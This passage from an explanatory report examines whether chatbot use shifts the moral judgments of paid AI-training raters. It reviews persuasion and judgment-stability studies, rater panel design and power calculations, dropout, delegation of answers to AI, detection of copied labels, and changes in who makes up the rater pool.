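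### From persuadable people to a shifted pool of raters

AI can change people's moral judgments, and the evidence doesn't depend on any one of these designs. The effect appears in studies that excluded few participants, in studies that randomly assigned the direction of the advice, and for everyday dilemmas as well as trolley problems. Many participants, like many raters, were doing paid tasks online. However, none of these experiments studied raters doing rating work, and people's moral answers also vary from one occasion to the next without AI.

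To predict how these effects would change the judgments of a pool of raters, one has to know which way ordinary chatbots lean. In these experiments, the researchers mostly chose the direction of the advice themselves. Lyu and colleagues programmed a principle into each chatbot, and Teng and colleagues gave theirs a target. Landes and colleagues told GPT-4o which option to argue for. Krügel and colleagues used answers that ChatGPT had given without such instructions, but selected equal numbers for and against.

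In Krügel and colleagues' second experiment, 70% of people approved of the push in the trolley problem after reasoned advice from ChatGPT in favor of it, and 27% approved after reasoned advice against it. If a chatbot gave each kind of advice half the time, about 48.5% of its users would approve. If it favored pushing 60% of the time, 52.8% would approve. The 43-point gap between the two kinds of advice would then shift average approval by 4.3 points, and evenly balanced advice would not produce this shift, no matter how many individuals changed their answers. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the experiment, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem.

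Ordinary chatbots may strongly favor one side on other moral questions, and raters may consult them far more often than any participant did in these experiments. Raters also use newer models than the ones tested, which could be more persuasive or more careful to present both sides. An experiment on ordinary use would give randomly chosen people access to an unmodified chatbot for weeks, let them ask whatever they liked, and measure their moral judgments without telling them which answers mattered. The persuasion experiments give good reason to run such an experiment, but they do not show that ordinary chatbot use has already changed raters' moral judgments.

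## Following the same raters over time

Measurement in the persuasion experiments ended within weeks. To learn how ordinary AI use affects raters, a developer could repeatedly ask the same people the same moral questions over months or years and track how much they use AI. Nobody appears to have published such a study of paid raters. Researchers have repeatedly questioned other groups, though, and found that many people change their moral answers within days even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

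### How often answers change on their own

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round to make people less likely to recognize the stories.

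About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they weren't just small shifts around the middle of the scale. More than half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma.

Few of the reversals look like considered changes of mind. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had already reversed an answer were more likely to reverse again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they made about a fifth of the reversals.

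Answers change much less within one sitting. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked people about personal conflicts posted on Reddit, gave them a short unrelated task, and asked again. In 5.3% of cases the person switched verdict or became less confident. Among people who instead saw how divided Reddit users were, the figure was 15.9%. So a developer who re-asks a question after ten minutes will overestimate how steady raters are from week to week. The result also shows that seeing other people's votes can shift raters a good deal, even without an AI argument.

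People who rate chatbot answers are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of such ratings, where one person gave different scores to identical content. One rater scored an AI's agreement with a political claim at 63 and then at 85, which the paper interprets as real engagement without a settled view. The paper classifies only one of the 44 as a genuine preference. The sample is small, and it is hard to infer people's reasons from their scores.

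### Choosing who gets a kidney

The most detailed evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including years of life gained, child dependents, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in a new random order each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions.

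Two of the repeated comparisons were fairly easy. In one, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but B had the advantage on the other seven features. In the two hardest, each patient had the advantage on four of the eight features.

For each person and comparison, Keswani and colleagues calculated

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person chose their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the comparison}},$$

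which runs from 0.5 to 1. On average, people departed from their more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and did so more on the harder comparisons.

The rate at which raters depart from their usual answer differs from the rate at which they switch answers between one session and the next. If everyone departs from their usual answer with probability $p$, independently each time, two answers from the same rater differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. With a 6% departure rate, about 11% of pairs of answers differ, and with a 20% rate, 32% do. The measure also makes guessers look steadier than they are. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would score 0.66 on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

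Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, because they were more common when people found a comparison difficult, weighed many features or took longer. But random noise also produces more switching on close calls, so the link with difficulty doesn't rule it out. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person whose values never change will choose the better-scoring patient 95% of the time when the gap in scores is 3, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5.

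The researchers also checked whether people's way of deciding had changed. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, which estimated how much weight that person gave each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict the answers to 10,000 random comparisons. If the models agree on a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of these, and would agree on $p_{\text{exp}}$ by chance, model stability is

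$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, if chance would give 50% agreement, 85% agreement is a stability of 0.7. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

Some of the disagreement between models comes from the fitting. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller kidney study, measured how much by creating an artificial respondent who followed fixed rules without error, such as always favoring the patient who had waited longer and consulting the next rule only in a tie. In the second of its two studies, models fitted to different sessions of this artificial respondent agreed on only about 89% of comparisons, while those fitted to different sessions of the same real person agreed on 80% to 83%, depending on the type of model. More than half of the apparent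 change in how people decided could therefore come from estimating their values from only 60 answers.

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose who should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analyzed 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. When nearly everyone agreed on a comparison, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four comparisons that divided participants most, they gave a different answer 10% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer on any of the six repeated comparisons. Accidental clicks explain little of this, because participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer on choices that differed from their usual answer, which suggests that they were torn.

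### Three patterns, several explanations

Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the median of each stability measure and found three patterns. The 196 people with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Another 55 gave less steady answers, but their models stayed similar, and they kept weighing many features. The remaining 153 were less steady on both measures and appeared to keep changing how much each feature mattered to them.

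These groups are only a rough guide to how stable each person is. Splitting people at the median puts half of them in the unstable group, however stable everyone is. The measure of shifting weights adds up the changes from session to session, so it can only rise, and random error would also raise it. Still, AI models trained on an individual's choices mispredicted that person's other choices 16 percentage points more often in the least stable group than in the most stable.

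People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely reveal why someone changed, even when researchers collect them over several sessions, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The same problem applies to AI influence, because a rater who absorbed a chatbot's view and one who reached that view alone give the same answer.

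### Building a rater panel

A panel is a group of people whom researchers measure repeatedly. To study AI's influence on raters, a developer could build one as follows.

1. Measure raters' judgments before they are heavily exposed to AI, and do it at least twice. Two early measurements show how much answers vary without new exposure, and they make it less likely that a fluke first answer becomes the baseline. It is too late to do this with raters who already use chatbots every day, so the developer would need to recruit people who use them little.
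2. Choose a set of anchor items, which are questions the developer will ask again in identical wording, and mix them in random order among ordinary tasks. Some should be close calls, which AI may influence most easily. Others should be cases on which people rarely waver, where even a small shift would stand out.
3. Log AI use, with raters' consent, including the dates, the topics and any AI text inside the rating tasks. Logging only conversations about the anchor items would be too narrow, given the evidence that discussing trolley problems can affect views on policy.
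4. Repeat the anchor items at regular intervals, perhaps monthly, and ask for a sentence of explanation on a few of them. Long gaps could miss temporary effects, since it is unclear how much of a chatbot's influence lasts beyond the two weeks over which Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues followed people.
5. Compare each rater's answers with that same rater's earlier answers.

The last step removes fixed differences between people. Let $y_{it}$ be rater $i$'s answer at time $t$, and suppose that

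$$y_{it} = a_i + b\,x_{it} + g_t + e_{it}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the rater's lasting disposition, $x_{it}$ is their AI exposure, $b$ is the effect of each unit of exposure, $g_t$ covers influences that affect everyone at that time, and $e_{it}$ is chance variation. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives

$$\Delta y_i = b\,\Delta x_i + \Delta g + \Delta e_i.$$

The disposition $a_i$ no longer appears. Suppose strict people tend to like chatbots. A developer who compared heavy users with light users at a single point in time would find the heavy users stricter and might blame AI. In a panel, each rater's strictness cancels out, whether it comes from upbringing, religion or temperament.

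### What a rater's own past cannot settle

The equation still includes the effect of events that touch everyone, $\Delta g$. If a widely reported court case makes people more accepting of assisted dying in the same months that all the raters start using chatbots, the change in each rater's answers will reflect both. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group of raters whose exposure changed by a different amount.

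Comparison groups don't rule out reverse causation, in which a change in someone's views leads them to use AI. A rater might start to doubt their church's teaching on divorce and discuss it with a chatbot because their old friends would disapprove of the question. Over the next few months, they might rate divorced characters more leniently. The panel would show their AI use rising as their judgments changed, even if the chatbot had no influence. Raters who had no doubts, and so no reason to ask, would not show this pattern, so comparing the two groups could make the chatbot look responsible.

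Repeated measurement helps somewhat. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) points out that panels can establish which of two changes came first. If raters' judgments usually change before their AI use rises, AI probably didn't start the change. If AI use rises first, AI still may not have started it. The rater with doubts about divorce might begin doubting in March, open the chatbot in April and change their ratings in May. The log would put AI use before the change in judgment, because nobody recorded the doubt. The chatbot may also have strengthened the existing doubt, in which case both contributed to the change.

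A developer could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which raters get free access to a chatbot first. Private doubts would then be equally common, on average, in the early and late groups. If raters chose when to start, a panel can show that AI use and moral change were correlated but cannot prove that one caused the other.

### How small a shift a panel can detect

Suppose 400 raters answer one yes-or-no anchor item twice, and 15% of them give a different answer the second time, close to the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. If 30 of those 60 raters switch from no to yes and 30 from yes to no, the overall approval rate stays the same.

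Score each rater's change as +1, −1 or 0. With balanced flips the average change is 0 and the variance is 0.15, because the squared change is 1 for 15% of raters and 0 for the rest. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{400}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points.

Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. This requires a true shift of about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.4 points here. About 22 more raters would have to flip one way than the other, for example 41 against 19.

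Following the same people makes the estimate much more precise. If the developer asked 400 different raters each time and about half approved, the shift would have to be 9.9 points. The panel could still miss effects that matter. By the earlier calculation, a chatbot that recommended pushing the stranger off the bridge 60% of the time would raise approval by 4.3 points compared with an evenly balanced one. The panel would detect a shift that size only about three times in five.

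Asking more questions helps. If raters' changes on different items were unrelated, averaging ten items would reduce the smallest detectable shift from 5.4 points to 1.7. In practice, someone who is in a harsh mood probably answers many items more harshly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a rater's changes on any two items, the standard error for $k$ items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{400}\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

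With a correlation of 0.2, ten items would lower the detectable shift to 2.9 points. A hundred would lower it only to 2.5, and no number of items could get it below 2.4. After the first dozen or so items, the developer would gain more by adding raters.

Averaging can also hide an effect. If a chatbot makes raters more lenient about white lies and stricter about eating meat, the two shifts may cancel out. The developer should therefore record in advance which way the chatbot leans on each item, and count movement in that direction as positive.

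All of these figures concern whether answers shifted, whatever the cause. If half of the 400 raters used AI heavily and the other half hardly used it, the developer would want to know whether one half shifted more than the other. To be detectable, that difference would have to be nearly 11 points with one item, or 5.7 points with ten items and the same correlation.

### When raters leave

The calculations also assume that all 400 raters keep answering, which is optimistic. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 completed five sessions, although doing so took little more than a week on average. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong offered a bonus for completing all three waves, and 262 of 288 people returned on time for the third.

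Longer studies lose people even when the sessions are far apart. Qureshi, Hays and Herman (2024), in *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, followed 1,678 people with back pain on a platform many researchers use to recruit participants. At three months 59% responded, and 42% responded at both three and six months. *The Road to Recovery*, which surveyed UK students through a similar platform, lost 81% of its participants in two years. The Understanding America Study, a long-running US panel, loses only 7% to 8% a year, according to *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025). A developer who already employs the raters may find it easier to keep in touch with them, at least until their contracts end.

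Dropout does the most harm when the raters who leave would have changed differently from those who stay, because it then biases the estimates, whereas random dropout only makes them less precise. Suppose AI shifts half of the raters by 10 points and has no effect on the others, so the average effect is 5 points. The shifted raters might leave more often, for example because they now hand their rating work to a chatbot and lose the job. If 60% of them leave and 20% of the others do, the average effect among those who remain is only 3.3 points.

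Age could produce a similar bias. Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner (2025), in *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, describe an Austrian election panel in which people took part in about 6 of 23 waves on average. The youngest participants dropped out soonest, while political views made no significant difference to dropout. They conclude that most analyses need no major correction for dropout. But a rater panel might need one if its younger members are also its heaviest AI users.

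The usual correction for dropout is to give more weight to the remaining raters who resemble those who left. If most of the young raters have gone, each young rater who remains counts for more. Qureshi and colleagues used this method and brought their later samples closer to the original one. It works if the remaining young raters have changed in the same way as the young raters who left. But if raters left because their views had changed, weighting by age won't show what they would have answered.

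### Refreshment samples

Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, explain that nobody can tell from a panel's own data whether dropout has biased it. They recommend refreshment samples, in which new, randomly chosen people answer the same questions at the same time as a later wave of the panel.

For example, suppose half of 1,000 raters approve of a certain lie. A year later 600 of them remain, and 60% of these approve. The 600 also started at 50%, so approval seems to have risen by 10 points. The developer then puts the question to a random sample of people from the original pool who were not in the panel, and 50% approve. If the sample represents the pool, the approval rate $q$ among the 400 who left must satisfy

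$$0.5 = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times q,$$

which gives $q = 0.35$. Approval rose by 10 points among those who stayed and fell by 15 among those who left, and the pool as a whole did not move.

Researchers can use the refreshment sample to estimate the missing people's average answer, but not to tell which of them changed. Two yes-or-no answers, combined with staying or leaving, give eight possible combinations. Deng and colleagues show that the panel and the refreshment sample together provide seven of the eight constraints needed to work out how common each combination is. For the eighth, they use a model in which the first and second answers each affect the chance of staying, but neither changes the other's effect.

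The method was tested on 500 simulated datasets in which people's second answers affected whether they left the study. The standard method assumes that leaving depends only on what researchers have already observed. Its 95% intervals never contained the true value of one important quantity in the model of second answers. With the refreshment sample, 98% of the intervals contained it.

For a rater panel, the assumption of separate effects could be a weakness. If raters who change their answer in either direction are more likely to quit, the chance of leaving depends on the combination of their earlier and later answers, which the model rules out. A developer would also need to draw the new raters from the same population as the original panel, but recent hires may come from a different one. One solution is to set aside a random part of the original roster at the start and not ask those raters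 the anchor items until later. Some of them will have left too, so the developer should keep a way to contact former raters and pay them to answer.

### When asking changes the answer

Repeated questioning can itself change what people think or report, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. A rater who gets the same question about euthanasia every month may read up on the topic, settle on an answer to save time, or guess what the developer wants to hear.

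In general surveys, answering repeatedly usually has only a small effect on people's later answers. Cornesse and colleagues measured this effect in 2020 with a large experiment in an established German panel. They randomly assigned most of the panel to 16 extra weekly surveys, mainly about the COVID-19 pandemic, and left 799 people on the usual schedule of one survey every two months. They then compared the two groups' answers to the regular surveys. After correcting for the number of tests, they found differences in 5 of 112 tests. Four of the five concerned the pandemic. For instance, people who had taken the extra surveys rated the virus 0.8 points less threatening to them personally on an 11-point scale.

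Studies of other panels have similar results. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* finds little evidence that taking repeated surveys changed people's answers in its American panel. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, compared Australians' answers across four waves. They found no clear increase in consistency, but a small rise in answers that make the respondent look good.

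These results are less reassuring for a rater panel than for a general survey. The German experiment found most of its effects on the main topic, which for a rater panel would be moral judgment, whereas a general survey covers many subjects. The participants in that experiment had also answered surveys for at least a year and a half before it began, so any early effects of joining a panel would already have happened.

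Raters also practice judging as part of their job, which could itself change their judgments. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 annotators to identify attempts to influence teenagers in written dialogues. Each annotator labeled 30 dialogues, worked through about 174 others over two weeks, and then labeled the first 30 again from scratch. The second time, the psychologists and communication experts listed 3.3 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.3, while the parents, teachers and teenagers hardly changed. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence, but the study had no comparison group that went without annotating, so other causes are possible. One is AI exposure, because AI wrote the dialogues before people edited them, so annotators read more AI text as they practiced.

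A developer can measure the effect of repeated questions by randomly varying how often raters see each anchor item. Some would answer it in every wave and others only in the first and last. If the two groups differ at the end, the repetition probably caused the difference. Comparing the panel with a refreshment sample is less informative, because the veterans have answered the questions before and are also the people who chose to stay. To separate the effect of practice from that of AI exposure, the developer can also randomly assign some raters to judge human-written texts instead of AI-written ones.

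## Studies of annotator workforces: delegated answers and changes in who rates

Some raters delegate their answers to a chatbot, so the answers a panel collects don't always reflect what raters think. Outside a fixed panel, the group of raters also changes as people join, quit or lose the work. Either can shift the average judgment even if no rater's own views have changed.

### How often workers delegate

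*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to do their tasks, based on a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. In June 2023, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar to summarize a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It labeled 21 of them (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required near-certainty. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

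Later surveys also found that AI use was common. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. They also found that AI-written answers were more uniform and more positive than human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, especially when describing social groups. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen signs, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them.

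All three studies concern free text, which takes effort to write and can be inspected for signs of chatbot use. A rater who scores a lie out of 10 has less to gain from asking a chatbot, but the score alone doesn't show whether they did.

The best evidence on ratings comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They matched these histories to the times when each person was working, and used an AI classifier to check whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The classifier detected this in 1% of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise over time. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices,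 ratings or exact answers, and about 55% involved attitudes, evaluations or other personal responses. These categories overlap, so neither figure gives the share that were subjective ratings, but participants evidently use ChatGPT for more than writing text.

The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots, and the researchers didn't have those histories. Paid raters may also delegate more than Prolific participants. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks, which describes much professional rating work.

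AI use also differs greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms. Copy-and-paste records and participants' admissions suggested that 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on MTurk used AI. Across their main surveys, suspected AI users gave different answers on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions and were, for example, more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. These differences could come from a chatbot's opinions or from people answering without reading. A third of the suspected users failed a reading check that chatbots pass easily, compared with 9% of everyone else, so many of them may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

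Evidence about the people who train commercial models is mostly anecdotal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost the work for using AI, and one saw colleagues using it "all the time". Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Such choices also change the labels without reflecting anyone's moral views.

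### How far delegation can move an average

If a share $d$ of answers comes from AI, the AI approves of an act at rate $a$, and people would have approved at rate $h$, delegation changes the average by

$$d\,(a-h).$$

If 40% of people approve of an act and a chatbot always approves of it, raters who delegate 1% of their answers to the chatbot raise approval by only 0.6 points. If they delegate 10%, approval rises by 6 points. A shift of several points on a platform like Prolific would therefore require either much more delegation than Sehgal and colleagues found or another cause.

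Chatbot use can be a serious problem in a small team even when the average rate of use is low. In the Prolific data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If one member of a ten-person team of specialists were such a worker and delegated everything, a chatbot would produce a tenth of the team's labels.

Delegation can also make AI look more persuasive than it is. A worker whose daily ChatGPT use was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of using it on a given submission. Heavy users' labels may therefore resemble a chatbot's more than light users' labels do, even if the chatbot hasn't influenced either group's views.

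Developers can't rely on raters to admit delegating answers to AI, or on ordinary checks to reveal it. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples admitted to using AI. For 60 of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study, the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the platform recorded a payment decision. Researchers had approved all 60. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's samples were, if anything, slower than everyone else, taking a median of ten minutes compared with six. Yet in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about 64% of the researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned unusually fast work as a clue, and reviewers on OpenAI projects watch for it too.

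### Checking labels when no answer is correct

On a factual task, a developer can check raters by slipping in questions with known answers. Moral questions rarely have answers everyone accepts, and a multiple-choice label contains no prose for an AI-text detector to analyze. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for agreement between raters beyond what AI use would produce.

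The developer has an AI label the same items and groups them by its label, $z$. Within each group, a rater gains credit for agreeing with another rater about the same item, and loses credit for giving the same answer as that rater about two different items. For yes-or-no questions, the expected score is

$$S=\sum_z P(z)\Big[P(\text{agree on same item}\mid z)-P(\text{agree on different items}\mid z)\Big].$$

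For example, raters might be marking jokes as demeaning or harmless. Among the jokes that the AI called harmless, two careful raters each mark 30% as demeaning. Both mark the same 20% as demeaning and the same 60% as harmless, so they agree on 80% of the jokes. One rater's answer about one joke would match the other's answer about a different joke by chance $0.3^2+0.7^2=58\%$ of the time. Each rater's score is the difference between these rates, $0.80-0.58=0.22$.

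A rater who copies the AI calls every joke in this group harmless. The copier's answers match a careful rater's 70% of the time, whether the two are rating the same joke or different jokes, so the score is zero. Two copiers always agree with each other, so they would rank above the careful raters on a simple agreement check. But they also always agree across different jokes, so they score zero here too.

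Real chatbots vary their answers, so copying doesn't always give a score of exactly zero. The method still works against simple copying if, after accounting for the AI's label, careful raters agree with each other more strongly than copied answers agree with careful raters or with one another. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that this condition generally held for ratings of toxic comments and preferences between chatbot answers when the developer's labels came from the same model the copiers used. They suggest that a developer who doesn't know which model was used should score raters against several models and keep the lowest score.

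They then replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. In the preference data, a real rater outscored a cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for a version of the score that ignored the AI's labels. For toxicity, the figures were 91% and 89%. The simulated copiers used GPT-4 for every answer. A rater who asks a chatbot about only a few hard cases would be harder to spot, and most people in the Prolific data used ChatGPT only occasionally.

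Moral disagreement is a deeper problem for the method, which assumes that careful raters are interchangeable and that their answers reflect a shared truth. Suppose a careful rater from a small religious community also marks 30% of the jokes as demeaning, but their choices are unrelated to the other raters' choices. This person agrees with the others 58% of the time whether the answers compared are for the same joke or different jokes, and so scores zero, like the copier. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would remove a minority's moral views from the data.

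A rater whom a chatbot has persuaded could also score near zero while answering sincerely, so the score can't distinguish delegation from a change of mind. A fall in someone's score is more informative than a low score, since the religious rater would have scored zero from the start. But the fall could still mean that the rater has begun copying a chatbot, come to agree with it, or stopped paying attention.

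### A supervised retest

Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory or supervised online sessions for studies that depend on genuine human responses. A developer could use such a session to check whether a shift in labels reflects the raters' own views.

The developer would prepare two sets of moral questions, matched on topic, difficulty and past approval rate. Each rater would answer one set during ordinary work and the other some days later, under supervision and without AI. The developer would randomly choose which set each rater answered first, so that small differences between the sets cancel out. The sets would contain different questions so that raters couldn't repeat answers they remembered.

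Suppose approval was 50% before these raters used AI much and is now 60% in their ordinary work. If it drops to 51% in the supervised session, most of the shift probably came from delegation or from a momentary influence, such as AI text the rater had just read. If it stays at 59%, most of the shift probably reflects a change in the raters' views. The retest doesn't show why their views changed, because organic change would also persist. A shift that lasts a few days also may not be permanent.

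Two more randomly chosen groups of raters would make the results easier to interpret. People may answer more carefully, or more respectably, when someone is watching, so one group should attend a supervised session with their usual chatbots available. This would show whether supervision alone lowers approval. To separate delegation from momentary influence, the other group could read AI-written moral advice at the start of a supervised session and then answer without a chatbot. If their approval rises back toward 60%, reading AI text can produce the shift without delegation.

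Nobody appears to have published a retest like this of paid raters' moral judgments. It would be cheaper than a long panel, but it needs the raters' cooperation. Raters who delegate the most answers have a reason to skip the session, so the developer should make it a paid part of the job and promise not to punish anyone for the results.

### Who takes up rating work and who stays

Even if every rater answers sincerely, the pool's average depends on who is in it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes an AI-training workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees earning extra money after hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports that journalists have also taken up the work. If a developer replaces general crowd workers with people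 like these, moral judgments might shift because the two groups already disagreed. Neither article measures moral views, so the direction of any shift is hard to guess.

Workers on research platforms also use AI heavily. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed Prolific workers without selecting for AI use. About 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 32% of those who answered a follow-up survey said they used it daily. To find out whether these workers use it more than the public does, researchers would have to ask the same question of people of similar ages in the same countries.

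Developers influence which raters stay in the pool. Cox reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Removing raters suspected of using AI should reduce delegated answers, but it may also remove some who just write that way.

Quality scores can shift the rater pool in the opposite direction. Many employers would want to test raters on "gold" questions, which already have an accepted answer. If those answers came from an AI, or from people who reviewed an AI's suggestions, the test favors raters who agree with the AI, and a careful person working alone could score poorly. The bias could be large. In the theme-coding experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, scoring the AI against labels shaped by AI suggestions raised its score on some themes by as much as 0.56 out of 1.

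In a hypothetical pool, half the raters agree with the AI on 80% of moral questions and the other half on 70%. The developer gives everyone 20 gold questions and keeps those who match the AI's answers on at least 15. About 80% of the first group pass, compared with 42% of the second. The first group then makes up 66% of the pool, and 79% after another round of testing. The labels have moved toward the AI's answers although no rater has changed their mind, delegated an answer or used a chatbot.

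Outsiders cannot easily tell how common this practice is. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems, so even the raters may not know what earns them a good score.

### When the instructions change

Raters often apply a developer's standards instead of their own. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wants, and then rate several possible replies. Internal documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

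Suppose a user asks whether it was right to cut off a brother over a small debt. A rater might personally prefer a comforting reply, but start giving the highest score to a blunt one after the company issues new instructions to mark down flattery. From the scores alone, raters would seem to have become less tolerant of the user's behavior. If an earlier model's flattery prompted the new instructions, AI did help cause the shift in scores, but not by persuading the raters.

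Recording which version of the instructions applied to each label makes it easier to detect rating changes caused by the instructions. If ratings change on the day the instructions are revised, and only for the kinds of replies the revision covers, the revision is probably the cause. The developer can measure its effect directly by leaving a random group of raters on the old version for a few weeks. Occasionally asking raters for their personal opinion, in a separate question from the official rating, would also help.

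### The same opinions in a different mix

Composition effects can be large even when no individual changes. Suppose that occasional AI users approve of some act 40% of the time and heavy users 60% of the time, and that these rates stay fixed. Heavy users grow from 30% of the pool to 70%. Overall approval starts at

$$0.7\times 40\% + 0.3\times 60\% = 46\%$$

and ends at

$$0.3\times 40\% + 0.7\times 60\% = 54\%.$$

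Approval of the act has risen by eight points as AI use has increased. AI may have persuaded raters to approve, but the same rise could occur without any persuasion during the period if the developer hired more people who already used AI heavily and already approved of the act.

Reweighting the later pool to match the original mix removes this effect. The developer counts each occasional user as $0.7/0.3\approx 2.33$ people and each heavy user as $0.3/0.7\approx 0.43$, which returns weighted approval to 46%. With 1,000 raters in the later pool, the weighted average is only about as precise as an unweighted average from 568 raters. Reweighting would not work if one group had left altogether, because there would be no answers from that group to weight.

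A more serious flaw of reweighting by AI use is that it can hide a real effect of AI. Suppose the pool consists of the same people throughout. At first 30% of them are heavy users, and later another 40% become heavy users. As they do, a chatbot raises approval in this second group from 40% to 60%. Overall approval again rises from 46% to 54%, but this time AI caused the entire increase. Reweighting to the original mix still gives 46%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. Reweighting treats the shift toward heavy use as a change in who is rating, when it was part of how AI changed people's minds.

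A safer approach is to weight by characteristics that AI use couldn't have altered, such as age, country of upbringing or moral answers from before the rater used chatbots. This corrects for hiring more young people, for example, without removing the effect of AI on them. It works only if those characteristics account for the differences between earlier and later recruits that affect their moral judgments. Heavy users who join in 2026 may differ from people of the same age and country who joined in 2023, perhaps because the 2023 recruits were technology enthusiasts and the 2026 recruits had just lost office jobs.

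Following only the raters who are present at both dates avoids the problem of new arrivals but brings back the dropout problem of panels. It also can't show whether AI influenced the new arrivals before they were hired. Someone who starts rating in 2026 may already have used chatbots for three years. If this person's first answers are more lenient than those of earlier recruits, the developer's employment records can't show whether the person was always lenient or became so through AI.

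## Asking again the questions in datasets from before chatbots

Researchers collected millions of moral judgments before ChatGPT's release, and several of these datasets are public. A developer with no early records of its own raters can ask raters the same questions today and measure how far answers have moved from this baseline, without waiting years for a panel study. The value of the comparison depends on what the original researchers asked and what data they kept.

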